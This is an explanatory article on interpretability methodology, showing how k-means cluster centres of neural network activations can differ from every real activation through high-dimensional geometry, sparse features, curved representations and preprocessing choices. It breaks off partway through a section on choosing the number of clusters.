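# Averaging artefacts in clustering of neural network activations

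## What is a cluster centre, and why do researchers cluster activations?

A cluster centre is the average of the data points that a clustering algorithm has put in one group. In interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally, the data points are usually activations, which are the vectors of numbers that a layer of a network computes for one input or part of an input. A network produces far more activations than anyone could inspect, so researchers sort them into groups and work with one vector per group. They draw that vector as a picture, name it after the words or image parts in its group, or push other activations toward it to change the network's output.

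A cluster centre is a vector, normally the mean of the cluster's members, which are the real activations assigned to that cluster. The network produces the members, but the researcher calculates the mean, which can have properties that no member has. Such a property is called an averaging artefact.

### Activations in image networks and language models

An image network passes an image through a series of layers, most of which keep a coarse map of it. At each position on the map, the layer computes one vector, which depends mainly on the patch of the image around that position. A layer with a 14-by-14 map and 512 numbers at each position therefore produces 196 activations for one image.

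A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which carry one vector per token through all their layers. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream, and "the activation of a token at layer 12" usually means that token's total after layer 12. Because layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, the same word usually has different activations in different sentences.

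Activation datasets quickly become large. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used 2,048 numbers per token from the language model Qwen2.5-3B. A batch of 128 passages of 128 tokens each gives 16,384 activations at one layer. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) used 100 million activations to fit each of its maps of a layer.

Each activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. Researchers often assume that a feature, a property the network represents, corresponds to a direction in this space. Clustering relies on the weaker assumption that nearby activations have something in common.

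### How k-means works

The most common clustering algorithm for this purpose is k-means. In its usual form it runs as follows:

1. Choose k, the number of clusters, and place k starting centres, for example on k randomly picked data points.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

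Both steps serve a single objective, the sum of squared distances between the points and their centres:

cost = Σ ‖x − μ(x)‖²

The sum runs over all data points x, and μ(x) is the centre of x's cluster. Step 2 lowers the sum while keeping the centres fixed, and step 3 lowers it while keeping the assignments fixed.

We can easily check on a small example that the mean is the right place for a centre in step 3. If a cluster consists of four points at the corners of a rectangle, (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 2), their mean is (2, 1).

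| Candidate centre | Squared distances to the four points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the mean | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 10, 2, 10 | 24 |
| (0, 0), a real point | 0, 16, 4, 20 | 40 |

For a centre at any position (a, b), the total is 20 + 4[(a − 2)² + (b − 1)²]. The bracket is the squared distance between the candidate and the mean, so any move away from the mean increases the total. The same holds for any number of points in any number of dimensions. The *Clustering* chapter of MMiDS, an online textbook on the mathematics of data science, proves this by splitting the total into a separate quadratic for each coordinate, which is minimised by the average of that coordinate. Because each coordinate is averaged separately, the resulting combination need not occur in the data. In the rectangle, no point has a first coordinate of 2 or a second coordinate of 1, so the best centre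 is not a data point. Choosing a data point as the centre instead doubles the total.

Neither step can increase the sum of squared distances, so the sum converges, but not necessarily to its lowest possible value. Suppose k = 2 on the same rectangle, with one centre at (2, 0) for the bottom pair and the other at (2, 2) for the top pair. Each corner lies at a squared distance of 4 from its own centre and 8 from the other, so no point changes cluster and the algorithm stops with a sum of 16. Grouping the corners into a left pair and a right pair would give a sum of 4.

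MacQueen's 1967 paper *Some Methods for Classification and Analysis of Multivariate Observations*, which gave k-means its name, describes a similar trap using a rectangle slightly longer than it is wide. Unlike the algorithm above, his version takes points one at a time and adjusts the nearest mean after each.

MacQueen came to k-means from a communication problem that helps explain what the mean is for. One person sees a random point and can send another person only one of k messages. The receiver must act as if the point were at a fixed location chosen for that message, and is penalised in proportion to the squared error. The location that minimises the average penalty is the mean of all the points that lead to the message, even if no point ever falls there.

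### Other tools that meet the cluster centre

Clustering competes with, and often borrows from, several other interpretability methods.

The best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. An encoder computes a weight for every vector in the dictionary, training pushes most of the weights to zero, and a decoder adds up the weighted vectors. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses for comparison one SAE with 16,384 dictionary vectors for a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. K-means also produces a dictionary, made up of the cluster centres, but it represents each activation by exactly one centre at full weight. If an activation combines a topic, a grammatical role and a language, an SAE can in principle represent each with its own vector,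 while k-means must assign the whole combination to one centre.

The logit lens turns an activation from the middle of a language model into words. A language model's last step converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an activation from an intermediate layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

Feature visualisation serves a similar purpose for image networks. An optimiser starts with an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels until the network's activation at a chosen layer points as strongly as possible along a chosen vector. The resulting synthetic image shows what kind of input produces activations along that vector.

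Both methods accept any vector of the right length, so they return a word list or a picture for a cluster centre just as they do for a real activation, even if the network never produces anything similar to that centre.

Patching tests how an activation affects a network's output. A researcher replaces the activation while the network processes an input, lets the remaining layers run, and observes the change. A milder variant, called steering, shifts the activation part of the way towards the replacement. Shafran and colleagues, for instance, replace an activation x with (1 − α)x + αμ, where μ is a cluster centre and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the later layers receive the centre itself.

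### Who clusters activations, and for what

Researchers clustered activations before any of these tools existed. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in two- and three-word sentences built from 29 words. He saved the 150-number hidden vector for each of about 27,000 word occurrences and averaged the vectors for each word. He then grouped the 29 averages using hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by joining the most similar items first. The tree separated nouns from verbs and animate nouns from inanimate ones, although the inputs carried no information about word classes.

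A footnote in the same paper records Tony Plate's warning that averaging can create groups. The hidden vectors depended heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same words, so their averages would be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. With a modern cluster centre, the worry is instead that the average resembles none of the cluster's members. Elman recommended clustering the individual occurrences as a check, which is still a sensible place to start.

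The ACE method made clustering popular in image networks. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) cut photographs of one class, such as police vans, into segments at three resolutions. They ran each segment through the classifier Inception-V3, grouped the activations with k-means, dropped segments far from their cluster's centre, and scored how much each group mattered to the classifier's prediction. People asked to pick the odd one out of six segments were right 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% of the time with groups that humans had labelled. They were judging real image segments, so their success is evidence that the segments within a group are similar, but it doesn't show whether the centres look like anything.

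Much later work also uses centres mainly to sort activations into groups. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*, cluster the activations at each image position and colour the image by cluster to show which parts a network processes alike. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, run k-means at several layers and describe each input by the sequence of its nearest centres. In a classifier that had learned to tell cats from dogs by a coloured patch, 4,576 of the 4,578 images on one path had a blue patch. For language models, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) includes k-means in a comparison of ways to sort 10,000 prompts in 20 languages by their SAE activations. In all of these studies, a reader can check the groups directly.

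Other researchers use the centre itself. Yu and colleagues take a cluster's mean as its "concept vector", remove that direction from an activation and measure how far the model's confidence falls. Shafran and colleagues start from k-means centres, refine them into as many as 32,000 regions per layer of Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B, and steer the model toward a region's centre. Rumbelow uses region averages to detect concepts in text, although her method anchors each region on a real activation. The Activation Atlas, a visual map of an image network from 2019, shows averaged activations as pictures.

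K-means, which represents each cluster by its mean, is popular in good part because it scales to large datasets. In a scaling test by Yu and colleagues, hierarchical clustering used about 229 gigabytes of memory at 200,000 tokens and failed beyond that, while k-means handled 500,000 tokens in under 18 gigabytes. Kroeger and Bindschaedler found hierarchical clustering and two other alternatives too computationally demanding for a large vision transformer. Neither finding concerns whether the mean accurately represents the activations in a cluster.

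### Three claims about one vector

Researchers use a cluster centre to make three different claims, sometimes about the same vector in the same paper.

One way to read a cluster centre is as a **summary** of a group, meaning that the group's activations lie around that location. The closer the members are to the centre, the better it summarises them. The mean is always the best single summary under squared error, but it may still be a poor one when the members are widely scattered.

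Researchers can also use a centre as a **direction** for detecting or controlling a property, such as the language of a text. They might claim that activations pointing in this direction come from French text, or that pushing an activation in this direction makes the model write French. To test the first claim, they need to try the direction on new texts, some French and some not. To test the second, they need to push activations in this direction and compare the effect with a baseline, such as a push of equal size in another direction. A direction can pass both tests even if it doesn't match any activation the network produces.

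The strongest claim is that the centre is a **depiction** of a pattern the network produces. Researchers make this claim when they present a feature visualisation of a centre as what the network has learned to detect, or read the logit lens's word list for a centre as the content of a typical member. As Rumbelow points out, the mean of a set of activations "need not be anything the model ever produces". Supporting the claim therefore requires real activations that lie near the centre and give the same picture or words.

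The squared-error objective supports only the claim that a centre summarises its cluster. It depends only on the positions of the activations and the centres. It doesn't measure what the network outputs when an activation moves toward a centre, so a low error cannot show that the centre works as a direction. It also doesn't require any member to lie close to its centre. An error of zero would mean that every member lies exactly on its centre, but k-means only finds a low error for the k it is given. In the rectangle example with one cluster, all four points are more than two units from the centre even at the lowest possible error.

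## Why can the average of many activations resemble none of them?

The mean of the rectangle's four corners lies in the middle, where there are no points. Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and with that many, the middle is usually empty. Sparse features and curved arrangements of activations can also leave the mean in empty space, even in two or three dimensions.

### Distances and lengths in any cluster

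Each member x of a cluster is the centre m plus a deviation d. The deviations sum to zero because m is the mean of the members. The cluster's spread, S, is the average of ‖d‖², the squared distance from a member to the centre.

The squared length of a member is

‖x‖² = ‖m + d‖² = ‖m‖² + 2 m·d + ‖d‖²

Averaging over all members removes the middle term, because the deviations cancel. This leaves

‖m‖² = (mean of ‖x‖²) − S

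So if the members differ at all, the centre is shorter than they typically are, and the more they scatter, the shorter it gets.

The distance between two members depends only on their deviations, d and e. Its square is ‖d‖² + ‖e‖² − 2 d·e. Over all pairs, ‖d‖² and ‖e‖² each average S and the product averages zero, so the mean squared distance between two members is 2S. (This counts each member's pairing with itself. Without those pairs the figure is 2S × n/(n − 1) for n members, which is almost the same in a large cluster.)

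We can check this with the rectangle. Its corners have squared lengths 0, 16, 4 and 20, which average 10. Subtracting the spread of 5 leaves 5, which is the squared length of the centre (2, 1), since 2² + 1² = 5. The six pairs of corners have a mean squared distance of about 13.3, or 2 × 5 × 4/3.

In a large cluster, two members are typically √2 (about 1.4) times as far from each other as from the centre. So the centre may well come first in a list of the vectors closest to a given member, ahead of every real activation. This makes the centre look typical, although it may be the least typical vector on the list.

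### A cluster in 1,000 dimensions

For a cluster in 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each and a centre of length 10, the formulas give the following values. The cosine measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from member to centre | √1,000 | 31.6 |
| Distance between two members | √2,000 | 44.7 |
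| Length of a member | √(100 + 1,000) | 33.2 |
| Cosine between member and centre | 10 / 33.2 | 0.30 |
| Cosine between two members | 100 / 1,100 | 0.09 |

The cluster's coherence, which is the length of the mean of its members after scaling each to length 1, is about 0.30, so the scaled members are more than three times as long as their centre. The average cosine between members is the square of the coherence, 0.09, so they are almost perpendicular to one another.

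In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all members lie close to the typical distance of 31.6 given in the table, rather than many lying near the centre and a few very far away. A member's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 1,000 terms, one for each coordinate. If the coordinates vary independently and follow a bell curve, each term averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The sum averages 1,000, and because high and low terms mostly cancel, its standard deviation is only about 45. About 95% of the members therefore lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the centre. The same cancellation keeps most cosines within a few hundredths of the values in the table.

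To come close to the centre, a member would need a small deviation in nearly every coordinate at once, which becomes less likely with each added dimension:

| Dimensions | Share of members closer than half the typical distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.9% |
| 100 | less than one in a trillion |

A bell curve is densest at its centre in any number of dimensions, but in high dimensions the region around the centre has so little volume that almost no points fall there.

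The coordinates of real activations are correlated, so distances vary more than in this example. The formulas for distance and length still hold, because they don't assume independence. Suppose half of the total variance of 1,000 lies along one direction and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining 999. Some members are then much farther from the centre than others, but the 999 directions still add about 500 to each member's squared distance, so hardly any member is closer than about 21.

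Cosines need more careful interpretation than distances because they depend on where the origin is. Rumbelow notes that residual-stream activations share a large common offset, which makes the cosine between any two of them high. Shifting the example cluster until its centre has length 100 raises the cosine to 0.95 between member and centre and to 0.91 between members, without changing any of the distances. A high cosine is therefore poor evidence that members lie close to their centre, unless the researcher first subtracts the offset, as Rumbelow does.

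None of this makes the centre useless. Averaging cancels whatever varies among the members, which can help when the centre serves as a detector.

### Sparse features

Sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few features. If that is right, averaging activations changes which features are on as well as the length of the vector.

Suppose a layer represents 1,000 features in perpendicular directions, and each feature is either off (0) or on (1). A cluster collects activations with feature A on. Every member also has 9 of the other 999 features on, in a random combination. In the average, A stays at 1 and each of the others drops to 9/999, or about 0.009, so all 1,000 features are nonzero, compared with 10 in each member.

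Feature A makes up about 92% of the centre's squared length but only a tenth of each member's. A reader who ignores the centre's faint values could therefore mistake it for a pure example of A, which no member is. Each member has length 3.2 and lies 2.99 from the centre, which has length 1.04. About 92% of pairs of members have only A in common.

Real layers are probably less tidy. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) restates and extends the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions. If so, the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, and hundreds of faint features may partly add up to something that looks like a separate feature.

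Averaging can also combine features that exclude each other. If half of a cluster's members have only feature B on and the other half have only feature C on, the average has both features half on, although no member has both, or either one at half strength. Engels and colleagues call a representation a "mixture" if it splits into parts that are never active together, and their example is dog breed. If 100 breeds are equally common in a cluster of texts about dogs, the average has each breed at 1% of its full strength.

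We can find out whether a network ever produces such a blend only by measuring its activations. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, mention an earlier study of classifiers trained on images with several labels, in which the mean activation for a combination of labels ended up at the average of the means for the single labels. In that network, a vector halfway between the means for two labels corresponded to images with both labels.

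### Activations on a curve

Now suppose that the members lie on part of a circle of radius 1, spread evenly from angle −a to angle a. Their mean lies on the line through the middle of the arc, at a distance from the circle's centre equal to the average of cos θ:

(1/2a) ∫ cos θ dθ from −a to a = sin(a)/a

This is always less than 1, so the mean lies inside the circle.

| Members cover | Half-angle a | Radius of the mean | Distance from the mean to the nearest member |
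|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter circle | 45° | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A half circle | 90° | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| The full circle | 180° | 0 | 1 |

For a short arc with half-angle a in radians, the average falls short of the radius by a fraction of about a²/6. At a half-angle of 10° this is only 0.5%, so curvature has little effect on the average of a narrow cluster. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this for small neighbourhoods.

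*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* fits a flat surface to each activation's nearest neighbours and reports that only about 0.001% of the variance lies off that surface. This result applies to very close neighbours, but a k-means cluster can cover a much larger part of a curve.

Language models arrange some concepts in circles. Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B.

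The circles also affect what the models output. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and moved the weekday's activation to another day's place on the circle. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation did. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. The mean of all seven days lies at or near the centre of the circle, where the angle carries no information about the day.

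Averages of fewer days are harder to recognise as averages. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the mean of Monday and Tuesday lies halfway between their directions, at a radius of 0.90. The mean of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday lies in the same direction as Tuesday, at a radius of 0.75, so a researcher who checked only its direction would mistake it for a Tuesday activation.

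A point between Monday and Tuesday may still mean something to the model, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues saw nothing between the days in their first plots, but phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted Mistral's activations toward the next day. Later work strengthened the case for a continuous curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found that distances along such curves match distances between the model's output distributions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that moving activations smoothly from one class centre to another, for concepts such as colours and temperatures, also changed the outputs smoothly.

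For weekdays, the best evidence now suggests that the activations do not form a continuous ring. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth ring through the seven weekday averages in Llama-3.1-8B and looked for inputs whose activations fall in the gaps between days. Times of day shifted the activations by at most 6.3° along the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When they moved activations around the ring at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. It changed smoothly only when they intervened close to the output, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done.

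Gupta and colleagues also tried prompts that were ambiguous between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activations stayed close to one day's direction or the other's and moved toward the centre of the ring. At an even split between the two days, their average radius was 21–27% smaller than for prompts that specified one day. Averaging the two groups would give a point between the days, where few of the activations are. The researchers therefore analysed the groups separately, so that they would not mistake this average for a real intermediate state.

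In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday scattered by 0.65 ring radii within the plane of the ring, while neighbouring days were 0.90 ring radii apart. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven separate groups appeared. So even the average for a single day can be some distance from most of that day's activations, because it averages over their contexts.

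Weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. For continuous concepts, points along the curve may well be real activations, but the mean of a wide stretch would still lie inside the curve rather than on it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives another example, a language model that tracks a count as a position along a curve. The curve ripples through several dimensions, which helps to keep different counts distinguishable, and averaging over a range of counts flattens the ripples.

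Representations can also form curved surfaces. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) recovered a spherical map of the night sky from most of the open models of around 100 billion parameters that they studied. The mean of points spread evenly over a spherical cap is closer to the centre than the mean of points spread evenly along a circular arc of the same half-angle. For a cap of half-angle a on a sphere of radius 1, the mean is (1 + cos a)/2 from the centre, which is 0.5 for a hemisphere, compared with 0.64 for a half circle.

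### Neural collapse: when members nearly coincide with their mean

If a cluster's spread is close to zero, its centre lies close to its members and has about the same length and direction. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that image classifiers approach this state in the last layer before the classification step. They trained 480 networks of three types on seven datasets, and continued training after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. The activations for each class drew together around the class mean. The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre and equal angles from one another, and the networks came to choose the class with the nearest mean. In a fully collapsed layer, a class mean therefore represents the activations in its class well.

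The degree of collapse depends on the task. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) compares an easy dataset with a hard one.

*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* notes that, in the 2020 measurements, the variance within classes was about a ten-thousandth of the variance between classes for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For a reduced version of ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, the variance within classes was greater than the variance between them. Ordinary training may also stop too early for collapse to occur. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) followed an image network and a text classifier on two datasets each, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of training steps.

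Collapse is also largely confined to the training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) measured it separately on training images and new ones. The training activations collapsed in many of the experiments, but the activations for new images never did. In one network, using k-means to choose the centres for the new images reduced the variance but did not bring it near zero. A researcher who clusters activations from new inputs therefore cannot assume they have collapsed, even if the network's training activations have.

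Earlier layers collapse less. Hui and colleagues saw this in a preliminary experiment with a small network, and *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports the same pattern in networks with six hidden layers.

Even a small remaining spread can contain distinct groups. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of the image dataset CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five merged labels until it appeared to have collapsed. They could still recover the original ten classes by clustering the activations. The mean of a merged class is very close to all its members in absolute terms, but it averages over two separable groups.

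Language models do not meet the conditions under which researchers expect collapse. Wu and Papyan explain that the models' vocabularies are far larger than the number of dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, training usually ends after a few passes over the data, and the same context can have several continuations. In the children's stories that Wu and Papyan used for training, a comma follows only three-quarters of the openings "Once upon a time". A model cannot place that context both at the mean of the contexts followed by a comma and at the mean for each of the other continuations.

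Among 230 models with up to 205 million parameters, Wu and Papyan nevertheless found less variability within classes in the larger ones. Their measure divides the variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means, so its value falls when all activations grow by the same factor. Abrahao (2026) reports in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that a measure of this kind produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of his own work, so it is unclear how much of Wu and Papyan's trend reflects tighter clusters.

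Abrahao instead used shares of the total variance, which do not depend on scale. He grouped the late-layer activations of 14 language models by the token that came next in the text. Variation within these groups made up 79–91% of the total variance in 13 of the models and 69% in the other, GPT-2 XL. The share showed no consistent trend with model size. He argues that this variance stores information about context that the model needs for its predictions, so more training shouldn't remove it. He proves a version of this claim for categories of two tokens.

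These shares are close to the one in the 1,000-dimension example, where the spread makes up 1,000 of the mean squared length of 1,100, or 91%. In Pythia-1B, one of the models Abrahao measured, the share is also 91%. Once the overall mean is subtracted, the average activation for a next token in that model is typically about 0.29 times as long as the activations it averages, compared with 0.30 in the example. With as many clusters as there are tokens, k-means would normally find tighter groups than these, because it minimises the spread directly. How much tighter depends on the number of clusters and on how the researcher prepares the activations.

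## Which choices in k-means and related methods produce misleading averages?

K-means averages the activations in each cluster, so any choice that changes a cluster's membership also changes its average. The first such choice is how to scale the dimensions, which the analyst decides before running the algorithm.

### Scaling the dimensions

Dimensions with a large variance contribute most to the squared distance between two activations. Suppose one dimension of a layer has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 999 each have a standard deviation of 1. The first dimension then accounts for 10,000 of the total variance of 10,999, or 91%.

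K-means with eight clusters would divide the first dimension into eight intervals and ignore the other 999. This would account for about 88% of the total variance, which looks like an excellent fit, even though activations within each cluster would vary as much in those 999 dimensions as activations picked at random. Every centre would be close to the overall mean in all dimensions except the first.

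Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found dimensions like this in four language models and called them rogue dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, one dimension averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. To measure the effect on distances, they removed the dimensions with the highest variance and compared the distances between random pairs of tokens before and after. In layer 9 of GPT-2, removing 3 of the 768 dimensions left distances that explained only 0.2% of the variation in the original ones. BERT was much less affected, with at least 92% explained in every layer except two. (For the other two models, the paper lists the same values for Euclidean distance as for cosine similarity, which may be a copying error.)

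The rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, so clusters based on them may mostly reflect punctuation and position. They also seem to have little effect on some models' predictions, which barely changed when Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant dimensions in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero.

The usual remedy is standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

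z = (x − μ)/σ

After standardisation, every dimension in the example supplies 0.1% of the variance. In the four language models, standardisation brought the similarities between words closer to human ratings in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it leaves the variances unchanged.

The effect of standardisation depends on the data as well as the model. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared similarity rankings before and after standardisation. For Llama 2, the correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.93 on three sets of sentences but only 0.65 on a fourth.

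Giving every dimension equal variance can make clustering worse, because it also gives more weight to dimensions that contain mostly noise. In *Discrete Speech Unit Extraction via Independent Component Analysis*, Nakamura, Choi and colleagues (2025) sorted activations from a speech model into 2,000 clusters and trained a second network to transcribe speech from the cluster numbers alone. Standardisation cut the character error rate on a harder set of English recordings from 9.2% to 7.6%. Whitening, which also removes the correlations between dimensions, did equally well there but raised the error rate on a multilingual test from 22.9% to 27.1%. These error rates measure how well the clusters separate different sounds, not whether any centre resembles its members.

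*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* applies a log transform to SAE activations before clustering, because most of them are zero and a few are very large. This changes the shape of the distribution and therefore the average. The ordinary mean of 0, 0, 0 and 100 is 25, while averaging log(1 + x) and converting back gives about 2.2, and neither equals any of the four values.

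### A few enormous values

Language models also produce extreme values only at particular tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, where "activation" means a single number rather than a whole vector. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557, while the median size of the numbers in that layer is 0.2.

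These values behave like constants. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages, the model performed as well as before, but setting them to zero cut its mean accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that, in Qwen3-4B, the whole vector of such a token keeps nearly the same length and direction across inputs and later layers. A cluster of only these tokens therefore has a realistic centre.

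Tokens with massive values distort a mean that also includes ordinary tokens. In LLaMA2-7B activations from texts of 128 tokens, the first tokens alone add about 20 to the mean of the largest dimension. That is about a hundred times the size of a typical value and less than a hundredth of a massive one. Subtracting this mean gives every ordinary token a value of about −20 in that dimension, which makes their directions look more similar than they are. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the tokens with massive values out of the mean.

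Massive activations and rogue dimensions are different problems. In two Llama 2 models, Sun and colleagues found no overlap between the dimensions with massive activations and those with unusually large values across many tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied last-layer dimensions that are extreme for most inputs and concluded that they help models predict frequent words. This is some evidence that dominant dimensions can affect a model's behaviour.

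*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared 25 models and found that very few directions account for 90–95% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but not in the Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2 models it tested. In those layers, the largest values reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. But a model's family does not reliably predict whether it has extreme values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that values in Gemma-3 can exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number that a common 16-bit format can store.

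Newer models are unlikely to lose massive activations by accident. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced them to a single dimension in the input to one feed-forward block, which determines whether a token develops them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes two small models with a separate, protected channel for their answers. Massive activations formed again inside that channel during training.

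### Centring and unit length

Ordinary k-means finds the same clusters with or without centring, because subtracting the same vector from every activation leaves the distances between them unchanged. The cluster centres shift by the subtracted vector.

Centring matters when comparing directions. In the last layer of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine of 0.885 between random tokens, and one dimension contributed 76% of it. The common offset of language-model activations can therefore lie mostly in a few dimensions. The offset also affects comparisons between cluster centres. In the speech model that Nakamura and colleagues studied, the cosines between centres were around 0.6 without preprocessing and close to zero after each of four methods that all subtract the mean. Someone who saw only the first cosines might have concluded that the clusters had a lot in common.

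Many researchers subtract the offset and then scale each activation to length 1, because they expect features to correspond to directions. Spherical k-means is the version of k-means for such vectors. It assigns each unit-length activation u to the centre with the highest cosine, adds up the members of each cluster, and rescales the sum to length 1:

centre = Σu / ‖Σu‖

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses this method to sort training examples into 512 clusters according to their SAE activity.

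Scaling vectors to unit length gives a very short vector as much influence as a long one, even though a little noise can completely change a short vector's direction. *Anatomy of Post-Training* therefore sets aside the 5% of examples with the least activity, nearly 13,000 in total, before clustering.

The rescaling of the centre can hide how much its members disagree. Coherence, the length of the mean before rescaling, measures this disagreement. For n unit-length members,

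c = ‖u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ‖ / n

This also equals the average cosine between the members and the centre's direction, and the spread of the members is 1 − c².

| Coherence | Corresponding angle between member and centre | Spread | Length of the centre after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.99 | 1 |

A hundred unit-length activations that are all perpendicular to one another have a coherence of 0.1, which is the length of their mean. Rescaling the mean to unit length makes it as long as the centre of a tight cluster, which hides that the activations share no direction.

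Rumbelow rescales region means in this way but saves each region's coherence, c, with its mean. She also combines coherence with the number of members, n, in a score, log₁₀(nc²), to predict which regions will reappear when the activations arrive in a different order. This score's rank correlation with stability is about 0.68, compared with 0.30–0.43 for coherence alone.

A reproducible mean may still resemble its members poorly, because the score nc² rises with the number of members (n) as well as their coherence (c). A region with 10,000 members and a coherence of 0.3 scores 900, while one with 10 members and a coherence of 0.9 scores about 8. The mean of the large region is much more likely to reappear, even though its members typically point 73° away from it.

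Leaving the centres unscaled has a different side effect. If a researcher runs ordinary k-means on unit-length activations, the squared distance from an activation to a centre of length c is

1 + c² − 2c cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. Suppose an activation has a cosine of 0.3 with a tight cluster's centre (c = 0.9) and is perpendicular to a loose cluster's centre (c = 0.2). Its squared distances are 1.27 and 1.04, so it joins the loose cluster, with which it has nothing in common. Loose clusters can collect leftovers in this way, which makes their averages even less representative. Spherical k-means would put the activation in the tight cluster.

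A researcher can also mix the two rules without noticing. In the k-means baseline that Yu and colleagues describe, the algorithm clusters the activations directly, but new tokens are assigned to the centre with the highest cosine similarity. When the centres differ in length, this may put a new token in a different cluster than k-means would.

### The number of clusters

If k is too small, k-means merges distinct groups, and in high dimensions this may increase the squared error only slightly. Suppose two groups of equal size each have a variance of 1 in all 1,000 dimensions, and their centres are 20 apart. The groups do not overlap, because they are 20 standard deviations apart along the line between their centres. Merging them puts the new centre halfway between the groups, but raises the mean squared distance to the centre from 1,000 to only 1,100, because the separation adds 20²/4. A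 researcher who tries a second cluster will see the error fall by just 9% and may decide that the extra cluster isn't worth keeping.

Merging can remove important distinctions. In experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, the character error rate on the harder English recordings was 9.2% with 2,000 clusters, 12.9% with 500, and 33.5% with 100.

A larger k can separate merged groups, but does much less about the scatter within a group. K-means always returns k centres, even for a single continuous cloud, which it cuts into k cells. For a bell-shaped cloud with equal variance in 1,000 dimensions, a standard result from information theory says that k clusters can remove at most this share of the spread:

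1 − k^(−2/1000)

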